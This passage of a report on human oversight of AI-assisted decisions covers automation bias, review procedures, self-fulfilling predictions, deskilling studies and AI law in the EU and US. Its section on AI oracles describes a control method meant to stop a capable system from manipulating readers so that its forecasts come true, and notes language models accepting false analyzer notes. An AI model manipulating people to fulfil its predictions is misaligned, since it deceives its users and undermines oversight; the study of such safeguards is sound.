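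When Rosbach and colleagues put pathology experts under a ten-second countdown, the experts' average reliance on advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a 0-to-1 scale like the weight of advice. When wrong advice led an expert to abandon a right answer, the final estimate missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Each of these two averages comes from only 19 cases, and pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a clock on the screen. A deployer that adds checks without lowering case targets creates that kind of workload pressure, and staff will probably skip the checks on busy days.

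### Second readers

A second reader can catch what the first one missed, but only by looking at the case independently. In Skitka's simulator, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors. To give the second reader a better chance of catching mistakes, the software should hide both the system's answer and the first reader's decision.

The same applies if the second reader is another AI system. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models notes from an analysis program and had them look for security flaws in code. False notes that the code contained a necessary safeguard lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models were more likely to check them. Having a model verify each note separately, then showing it which notes had failed, recovered 12 points of accuracy for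 one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant. An AI reviewer told that the first system found no problem may likewise accept this without checking.

Software should refer some cases for a second reading automatically, such as those in which the first reader and the system disagree. Second readings are expensive, but if a deployer limits them by asking staff to refer only the cases they're unsure about, staff may refer too few. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people are less willing to admit uncertainty when they have an AI's advice. Offering money for accuracy made them admit it more often and ask for advice less often, but did not remove the AI's effect. If second readers almost never disagree with first readers, even on planted errors, they aren't adding protection.

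### Training

Training may satisfy a legal duty but still leave staff vulnerable to flawed advice, as doctors in Pakistan were despite their AI training. *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* reports a randomised survey experiment in which giving psychiatric staff basic information about these systems increased their trust in them. More trust helps if staff had been rejecting good advice, but it could make over-reliance worse.

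Skitka's participants followed fewer wrong directives after learning about commission errors, which suggests that training should cover specific kinds of mistake. Staff could practise on closed cases that the system got wrong, including some where it failed to flag a problem, and see the right answer after each one. The deployer can measure the benefit by planting wrong answers before the training and different ones a few months after it.

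### Whether people should justify overrides

Requiring a written justification only for overrides pressures staff to agree with the system, as it may have with VioGén. Dropping the requirement would remove that pressure but make biased overrides harder to detect. A fairer rule is to require staff to give a short reason whether they agree or disagree.

Lumbroso, writing about software built by AI agents, proposes that every consequential choice should be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. A benefits official might write "Refused because the March payslip shows income above the limit; would approve if that payment was a one-off." A supervisor can then look at the payslip, and the claimant can explain the payment. If the official wrote only "Refused in line with recommendation," neither would have anything to check. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with cases but has not tested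 it in a controlled experiment. The practice is failing if the reasons become identical from file to file, or if staff have the AI write them.

### A redesigned benefits decision

The official from the earlier example has 450 minutes to close 60 claims, which is enough time to read only 22 files properly. Three of the system's 60 recommendations are wrong. An agency could redesign the decision step as follows.

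| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the system | Should we approve this claim? | Which conditions for the benefit does the file show, and on which pages? |
| What the official sees first | The recommendation | Links to those pages and the claimant's own statement |
| First answer | None | The official records a provisional decision, then sees the recommendation |
| Full reading | 22 files picked at random | Every file that the official or the system would refuse |
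| Written reasons | 20 minutes, for overrides only | One line for every decision |

The agency concentrates on refusals because a wrongly refused claimant may be unable to pay the rent while waiting for an appeal. The software can't send likely refusals for a full reading at the start, because that would reveal the recommendation before the official had decided. Suppose the system recommends refusing 12 of the 60 claims and the official provisionally refuses two others.

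| Work on 60 claims | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Short check of every file, at 5 minutes each | 300 |
| Comparing the two answers and writing a reason, at 1 minute each | 60 |
| Reading the rest of 14 files, at 15 minutes each | 210 |
| Total | 570 |

The new procedure adds 120 minutes, or 27%. The agency would have to lower the daily target from 60 claims to 47, or employ nearly 13 officials for every 10 it has now. It shouldn't count on the AI to make up the extra time elsewhere. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of clinicians and found an average time difference of 0.4 minutes when they used a language model. The plausible range ran from about four minutes saved to five minutes added.

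Suppose a full reading catches 80% of errors, a short check catches half, and two of the three wrong recommendations are refusals. The old procedure then catches about 0.9 errors a day and the new one about 2.1, so catching each additional error takes roughly 100 minutes of work.

The agency could also have a second official read every confirmed refusal without seeing the earlier answers. At 20 minutes each, 11 refusals would take another 220 minutes a day. The first official would already have caught most of the wrongful refusals, leaving about 0.4 a day, and the second would catch about 0.3 a day. Preventing each one would therefore take more than 11 hours of reading, and longer if both officials believed the same misleading document. The extra time may be justified when a claimant could lose a home, but for smaller payments the agency could reread a random quarter of refusals, which would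 take 55 minutes a day.

All these timings and catch rates are assumptions, so the agency should try the new procedure with a randomly chosen half of its officials and plant the same wrong answers among those given to both halves. If the short checks take 30 seconds instead of five minutes, or officials provisionally approve nearly everything, they are probably waiting for the recommendation before considering the case themselves.

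## Watching for effects that build up with repeated use

An official who follows the redesigned procedure may handle each claim well and still miss a problem that appears only across thousands of claims or after months of use. A prediction can help cause the outcome it forecasts. If many organisations use the same system, one mistake can recur in all of them. Staff can also lose the skill they need to check the answers.

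### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a hospital's system predicts that 100 patients will die, when 30% of them would survive with treatment and none would survive without it. Doctors act on the prediction by withdrawing treatment from 80 patients, who all die. They treat the other 20, of whom six survive and 14 die. Since 94 patients die, the system looks 94% accurate. If the doctors had treated everyone, only 70 would have died, so 24 of the deaths counted as correct predictions were avoidable.

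In each of the 80 files, a reviewer would find a very sick patient, a prediction of death and then a death. The reviewer couldn't tell from the file whether the patient was one of the 24.

A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, measure a model's error in a way that takes this into account. They call the measure *performative risk*:

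PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ)

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts.
- Z is one case, made up of a person's features (such as age and test results) and the outcome.
- D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on the predictions of the model with parameters θ. The symbol ~ means that Z comes from this distribution.
- ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a number that says how wrong the model's prediction was in that case.
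- E means the average over all such cases.

Developers usually assume that the distribution D is fixed, meaning that changing the model changes the predictions but not what happens to people. Writing D(θ) instead allows the distribution to depend on the model's parameters, θ.

Performative risk still measures prediction error, not harm. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss for the hospital's 100 patients is 0.06. It would have been 0.30 if doctors had treated everyone. Withdrawing care lowered the average loss even though it left patients worse off.

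Performative predictions can also do good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early enough to prevent it. A deployer therefore needs to find out whether the predictions improve or worsen outcomes, and accuracy figures are a poor guide to this.

### Retraining can hide the effect

Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so more of them default.

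We can put numbers on this by adapting a coin-tossing example from the same paper. Suppose that 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would default if the bank treated everyone alike. For every ten points the model's prediction is above 50%, the bank's higher interest rate raises the group's default rate by three points, and for every ten points below, the lower interest rate reduces it by three. The bank's first model predicts 60% and 40%, and the actual default rates become 63% and 37%. The bank retrains the model on the new records, which moves the default rates again, and after several rounds they settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%.

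The predictions now match the bank's records exactly, but defaults in the first group are 4.3 points higher than they would have been if the bank had treated everyone alike. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining no longer changes it, and note that a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods for finding a stable model settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

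Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk would not protect these borrowers either. With squared error as the loss, that model predicts 75% and 25%. These predictions raise the first group's default rate to 67.5%, and the model scores well partly because they make people more predictable.

### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate. In their main example, a hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better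 to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose the two types of tumour are equally common, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones. When the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. But the gap between the groups widens, so the model becomes better at predicting who will survive. Its score rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 on the accuracy measure that researchers used for the bail scores, on which a coin toss gets 0.5.

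A model can also look less accurate because it helped patients. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them effective drugs, fewer of them have heart attacks, so the model's predictions look worse. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a tool that was helping its patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that how to interpret a change in accuracy depends on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now.

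| Treated before | Treated now | If accuracy rises | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everybody | High-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Low-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everybody | Low-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies to a simplified case with two groups of patients and one treatment, so a real hospital can't simply look up the answer. The results come from mathematics and simulations, and do not measure how often this harm occurs in practice. But the conditions for it exist, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

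Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best way to detect the harm is a trial that gives a random selection of caregivers access to the predictions and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. The Wisconsin and Utah trials tested bail scores in a similar way. In the example of the 100 patients, about 40 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the death rate from 70% to 94%. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 in each group, or more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

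A hospital that can't run a trial can audit treatment and outcomes at each level of predicted risk. The audit would show that doctors now treat only 20 of the 100 patients whom the system expects to die, and that six of those 20 survived. These results should worry the hospital however accurate the system looks. But the doctors may have picked the 20 patients with the best chances, so the results don't prove harm. Comparisons with earlier years can also mislead if other things have changed.

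### Feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, and commanders use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crime only where they go, and the software then uses what they find as new evidence of where crime happens.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a single officer who visits one of two areas each day. The more incidents recorded in an area, the more likely the officer is to go there. If a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the modelled officer eventually goes to the second area practically every day. Splitting visits in proportion to crime would send the officer there about 52% of the time. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends on the initial records and luck.

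The researchers then ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Crime rates would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the higher-crime of two districts, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where patrols go, reduced the error without eliminating it.

Their remedy is to discard the records of some crimes that patrols discover, with a larger share discarded in the areas patrols visit most. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another with the same crime rate, they will find nine times as much crime in the first. Discarding 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's makes the totals equal. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial product, this method brought patrols close to the correct split, though the results still fluctuated.

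These simulations show that the loop can occur, but not how strongly it has affected any real city. They also assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this, and warn that their remedy might fail if the assumption is wrong. A simpler precaution is to choose some patrols at random. A benefits agency that investigates only the claimants its software flags has the same problem, and can also investigate a random sample of the others.

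### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

An oracle scored on whether its forecasts come true can do well by giving answers that make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing this incentive by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. They designed the method for a highly capable system that might manipulate its users, and it works as follows:

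1. The oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. A random mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read it.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the real outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score for an honest estimate. Since the reward is always zero when people read the answer, the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

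Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts, but its published forecasts remained wrong. An oracle scored on published forecasts could have answered 10.5 for the same company and been right, because investors and customers would have pushed the profit up to that level.

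The method has several practical limits:

- It needs outcomes that an automatic process can measure. To score the answer to "Will this treatment work?", somebody has to try the treatment even though the answer is hidden.
- Users have to do without the hidden answers. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer.
- Learning can be slow. If the mechanism hides one answer in 100, it takes 10,000 questions to produce 100 scored answers, and some outcomes take years.
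- An honest forecast can still fulfil itself once people read it. Scoring hidden answers would teach the hospital's system that 70% of its 100 patients die under ordinary care, but doctors might still respond to a 70% risk by withdrawing treatment.

The method works better for warnings, because it forecasts what would happen if nobody read them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. The paper also proposes a version that hides answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so real users would get every answer. The accuracy of the forecasts would then depend on how well that model represents a world without the answers.

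### The same mistake in many places

When people work separately, some of their mistakes cancel out. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who tries all three has a one in 1,000 chance of being refused every time. If all three follow the same score, the chance is one in ten. The lenders make as many wrong refusals on average in both cases, but with a shared score the refusals fall on the same people, who can't get a loan by trying another of the lenders.

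In medicine, a shared system can also spread one expert's habits to every hospital that uses it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that counts plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A diagnosis requires that at least 10% of cells be abnormal plasma cells, and experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. A model trained on one specialist's labels learns that specialist's standard. If the specialist was unusually strict, every hospital using the model may miss patients just above the threshold, and a second opinion from another hospital with the same model won't help. Gitau infers this from how such models work and does not measure how often it happens.

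In Robodebt, the same averaging formula misjudged hundreds of thousands of people. Officials reviewing files by hand would also have made mistakes, but probably not the same one so many times. The number of people misjudged doesn't isolate the effect of repeating one error, because recipients also had to disprove their debts.

Human errors are not fully independent either, since colleagues share training and prejudices. Correcting a shared system once corrects it everywhere, but somebody has to notice the error first, and high overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of 950 common cells but only 40% of 50 cells of a rare type. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Gitau warns that such failures could affect the cell types most common in aggressive disease, and recommends reporting results for each type separately.

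A single deployer may also see too few cases to recognise a pattern. If an error affects one patient in 2,000, a clinic with 4,000 patients a year will see about two cases, which look like isolated mistakes. Across 500 such clinics, the error would affect about 1,000 patients a year. Clinics therefore need to pool their error reports, sorted by type of patient. They also need some cases that people have judged without the system, because a reviewer who uses the same model will tend to repeat its mistakes.

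### Lost skill: colonoscopy in Poland

People need skill to check an answer, and they may lose that skill if the system does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen, and the doctor decides what to remove.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI during roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it during roughly the three months after.

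| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If it reflects lost skill, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. They may not have missed more of the most dangerous ones, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

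The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Doctors may therefore have worked faster, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing data an important gap and suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remained after adjustment.

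Detection with AI was 25.3%, but it should have risen above 28.4% if the AI helped and nothing else had changed. The difference could be due to chance, or the AI may have only partly made up for lost skill. Busier doctors and different patients could also have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

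| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection differed significantly before and after AI. But for experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average by the last phase, and they may have improved through practice, which could hide some loss of skill. A few of them also did very few examinations in that phase.

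The trials also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. One possible mechanism is attention, since an earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. If the loss does fade, the Polish result is closer to what a hospital would face on the day its system fails, and the Norwegian result is closer to what would happen if it stopped using the system for good.

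Other studies are mildly reassuring but weak. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but it included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five trials, found that AI helped trainees detect more adenomas while they used it. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

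The evidence is a good reason to watch for lost skill, but it does not establish that AI causes the loss. It also comes from a single visual task, so it is a weak basis for predicting whether judges or benefits officials would lose the ability to assess a file.

### Periodic work without the system

A deployer can test for lost skill by having staff regularly decide some cases without the system. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose dividing the change in unaided performance between two tests by the time between them. If staff get 80% of cases right in January and 74% a year later, the rate is −0.5 percentage points a month. They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, but it is simple enough to use at work.

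The deployer needs about 770 cases in each round to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 74%. The cases should be equally difficult each time, and staff should not have seen them before. If some staff don't use the system, testing them too will show whether the cases have become harder. New staff should take a test before they start using the system, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they lost a skill or never acquired it.

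Relative self-reliance (RSR) won't show that staff are losing skill, because it leaves out cases they can no longer get right on their own. Suppose the system makes 1,000 errors and staff would get 700 of those cases right on their own. If their RSR is 65%, they keep 455 of those right answers. If their skill declines until they would get only 500 right, they keep 325, but their RSR is still 65%.

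Regular unaided work might also help people keep their skills, but a deployer shouldn't assume it will. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but detection in those examinations fell.

An agency can use the same unaided cases to look for the other problems. Suppose it picks 2,000 claims a year at random and has officials decide them without seeing the system's recommendations, which the software still records. If these claimants fare better than the rest, the recommendations may be doing harm. If the hidden recommendations are often wrong about one type of claimant, the system probably makes the same mistake wherever people use it. If the officials' accuracy on these claims falls from year to year, they may be losing skill. The agency should begin when it introduces the system, while officials are still used to working without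 it.

A hospital can't ethically hide an alarm from staff when the alarm is known to save lives. It can instead test their skill on closed cases, and it can measure a new system's effect on patients by introducing it first in randomly chosen wards.

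## Assigning duties to providers, deployers and overseers

Testing staff, lowering caseloads and deciding some cases without the system all cost money, and an organisation may do none of these things unless somebody has a duty to. The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer, but places no duty on the overseer personally. The duties of a nurse or judge who oversees a system come from their contract, the rules of their profession and general law.

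### The provider must make oversight possible

Article 14 of the Act applies to high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online guide to the Act, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

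- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

The point about automation bias applies particularly to systems that inform or recommend human decisions, so EU legislators did not assume that advice is safe because a person reads it. But the provider only has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, and the trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan suggested that awareness offers little protection.

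The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" supports a reading in which a warning in the manual is not enough and the provider must test whether typical users catch planted errors. No court has settled the question because the duty does not yet apply.

Being able to stop a system also helps less with an oracle than with an agent. If a hospital switches off a faulty risk-scoring system at noon, the morning's scores are still in patients' records, and doctors may keep acting on them. Besides an off switch, the hospital needs a way to find and mark the scores it has already received.

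Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, both people may just compare the same two faces, as police did before arresting Alvi Choudhury.

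### The deployer must assign people who can act

The duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* fall on the deployer, which must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also:

- follow the provider's instructions, and use relevant and representative input data where it controls the data;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
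- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who holds a post, but not whether that person is competent or has enough time to review a case. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but the "support" it requires should include it. The benefits official with 16 seconds for each unread file has training and authority but still can't provide meaningful oversight. An agency might reply that the article leaves it free to organise its own resources, so a regulator should ask for time logs.

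The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Nick van Terheyden waited seven months for an outside reviewer to reverse Cigna's denial, and the false order in Mississippi still mattered after fifteen months. The article requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a deployer should keep logs at least until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a court or public hospital may face no fine.

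### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a listed system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the oversight measures, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer must then send the results to the regulator.

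This requirement is weak because the deployer only has to describe its oversight. A hospital could write that a nurse reviews every recommendation without showing that nurses ever catch a wrong one. But the article requires an update when the deployer considers that something in the description has changed. A hospital that cuts the time for each review should therefore revise its assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

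This right applies even when the decision isn't solely automated, so a deployer can't avoid it by showing that an official really made the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, as the GDPR does for scores like SCHUFA's. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. It therefore has to name the evidence behind a refusal, as the one-line reasons suggested earlier for benefits officials would.

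### Start dates after the 2026 amendment

Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | Systems | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 | Listed uses, such as hiring, credit, benefits and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
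| Article 27 | Most listed uses, for the deployers described above | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Most listed uses | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, is in the ninth. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the general start date of August 2026 in place, so the right appears to apply already. However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and the Act largely exempts systems already on the market by then. A deployer could argue on either ground that nobody can use the right yet. A claimant who wants an explanation now should therefore rely on the GDPR as well.

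The exemption for older systems could last a long time. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private clinic could buy a triage program in 2030 that has never had to meet Article 14, because the first copy went on sale in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Buyers of exempt systems can write the requirements of Article 14 into their contracts.

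The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for regulated products where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones. It could limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers to a device even if the device's provider had been excused from part of the AI Act's design rules.

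The amendment weakened one duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter wording on competence and training will still apply to overseers of high-risk systems.

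### US state laws

The US has no federal equivalent, and state laws vary in how precisely they define the human's role. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations are among the most precise. From 1 January 2027, they give people rights when a business uses automated technology, without human involvement, to make a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Involvement counts only if the human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves an automated ranking without looking at anything else would fail the second condition. The regulations apply to businesses, so they do not cover public agencies or most nonprofit hospitals.

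In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on AI in consequential decisions, then postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026 while legislators debated changes. A deployer there has to check which version now applies.

Several states have dealt separately with health insurers, after reports such as ProPublica's on Cigna:

- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person has to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances.
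- Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

Signing denials in batches of 50, as a former Cigna doctor described, would be hard to reconcile with the Arizona law. The Texas law is stricter as written, because it might prohibit a denial based partly on the software's finding even if a doctor carefully reviewed the denial. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time per case or requires an insurer to show that its doctors catch wrong recommendations. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through a job.

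### Rules for judges

Courts mostly regulate themselves, and they disagree about whether AI may help write a judgment. Quebec's 2026 guidelines bar judges from using AI for legal reasoning or to draft the reasons for a decision. This rule addresses the risk that a judge who uses AI-drafted text also adopts its argument. It would have barred the use of Perplexity in preparing the Mississippi order, if the judge knew what the law clerk was doing.

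The US federal judiciary's interim guidance, which its administrative office distributed in July 2025, is more permissive. It cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces, and reminds them they are accountable for the result. It also encourages each court to write its own policy. A stricter rule can still fail, as the ban on ChatGPT in Judge Neals's chambers did.

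China's Supreme People's Court, by contrast, encouraged courts in a 2022 opinion to use AI in many parts of their work, including help with drafting legal documents. The opinion also states that AI may not decide in the judge's place and that the judge remains responsible for the decision. A Chinese judge may therefore start from an AI draft, which a judge in Quebec may not request, and the safeguard depends on what the Chinese judge does with that draft.

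A ban works only if the court can detect a breach, and a duty to verify works only if somebody checks the verification. Outsiders can't easily see whether either rule is being followed. According to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found that courts were already using AI for administrative and judicial tasks, mostly without attracting attention. A court could make either rule enforceable by recording which tools it used for each ruling, keeping the drafts, and letting a reviewing court see these records.

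EU courts will have legal duties as well as guidance to follow. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, so from December 2027 a court that uses one will generally have to meet the deployer duties in Article 26.

### Phillips v. Parlade: immunity for a ruling allegedly made by AI

A litigant who believes that a judge left the decision to AI has few ways to prove it or obtain a remedy. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada judge handling his divorce. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters as it appears in the rules. He concluded that Parlade had relied entirely on an AI tool that missed it.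 The mistake was weak evidence of this, since a hurried clerk could have made it too.

US judges are immune from personal lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously. This immunity does not cover acts that are not judicial or judges who clearly lack all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a judge who delegates her whole decision to AI has not performed a judicial act.

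On 12 August 2026 the federal court in Nevada dismissed the case and barred Phillips from bringing it again. The court considered what kind of act he was complaining about, not how the judge had performed it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before her, and Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside her chambers. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she used AI. The court did not have to decide whether she did, because under its reasoning she would have been immune either way.

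The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning follows long-standing doctrine, and there is a good argument for immunity. If losing parties could sue judges by alleging that a machine had written the decision, many would, and judges might start deciding cases in ways that avoid lawsuits. But immunity also removes one of the few procedures in which a litigant could have demanded records of who or what decided the case.

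The main remaining remedy is to ask a higher court to correct the ruling, through an appeal or a writ (an order to the lower court). This works when the errors are visible, such as the fake cases in Hannah Payne's order. If an AI tool writes a ruling with real citations and plausible reasons, an appeal court can review whether the ruling is right but will probably never learn whether the judge read the file.

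A litigant can also file a misconduct complaint. The law professor Amy Schmitz suggested judicial conduct commissions as a possible route and thought publicity was often the most effective one (The Washington Times, 2025). Discipline may deter other judges, but it doesn't change the case's result, and the federal complaints process excludes complaints that merely dispute a ruling.

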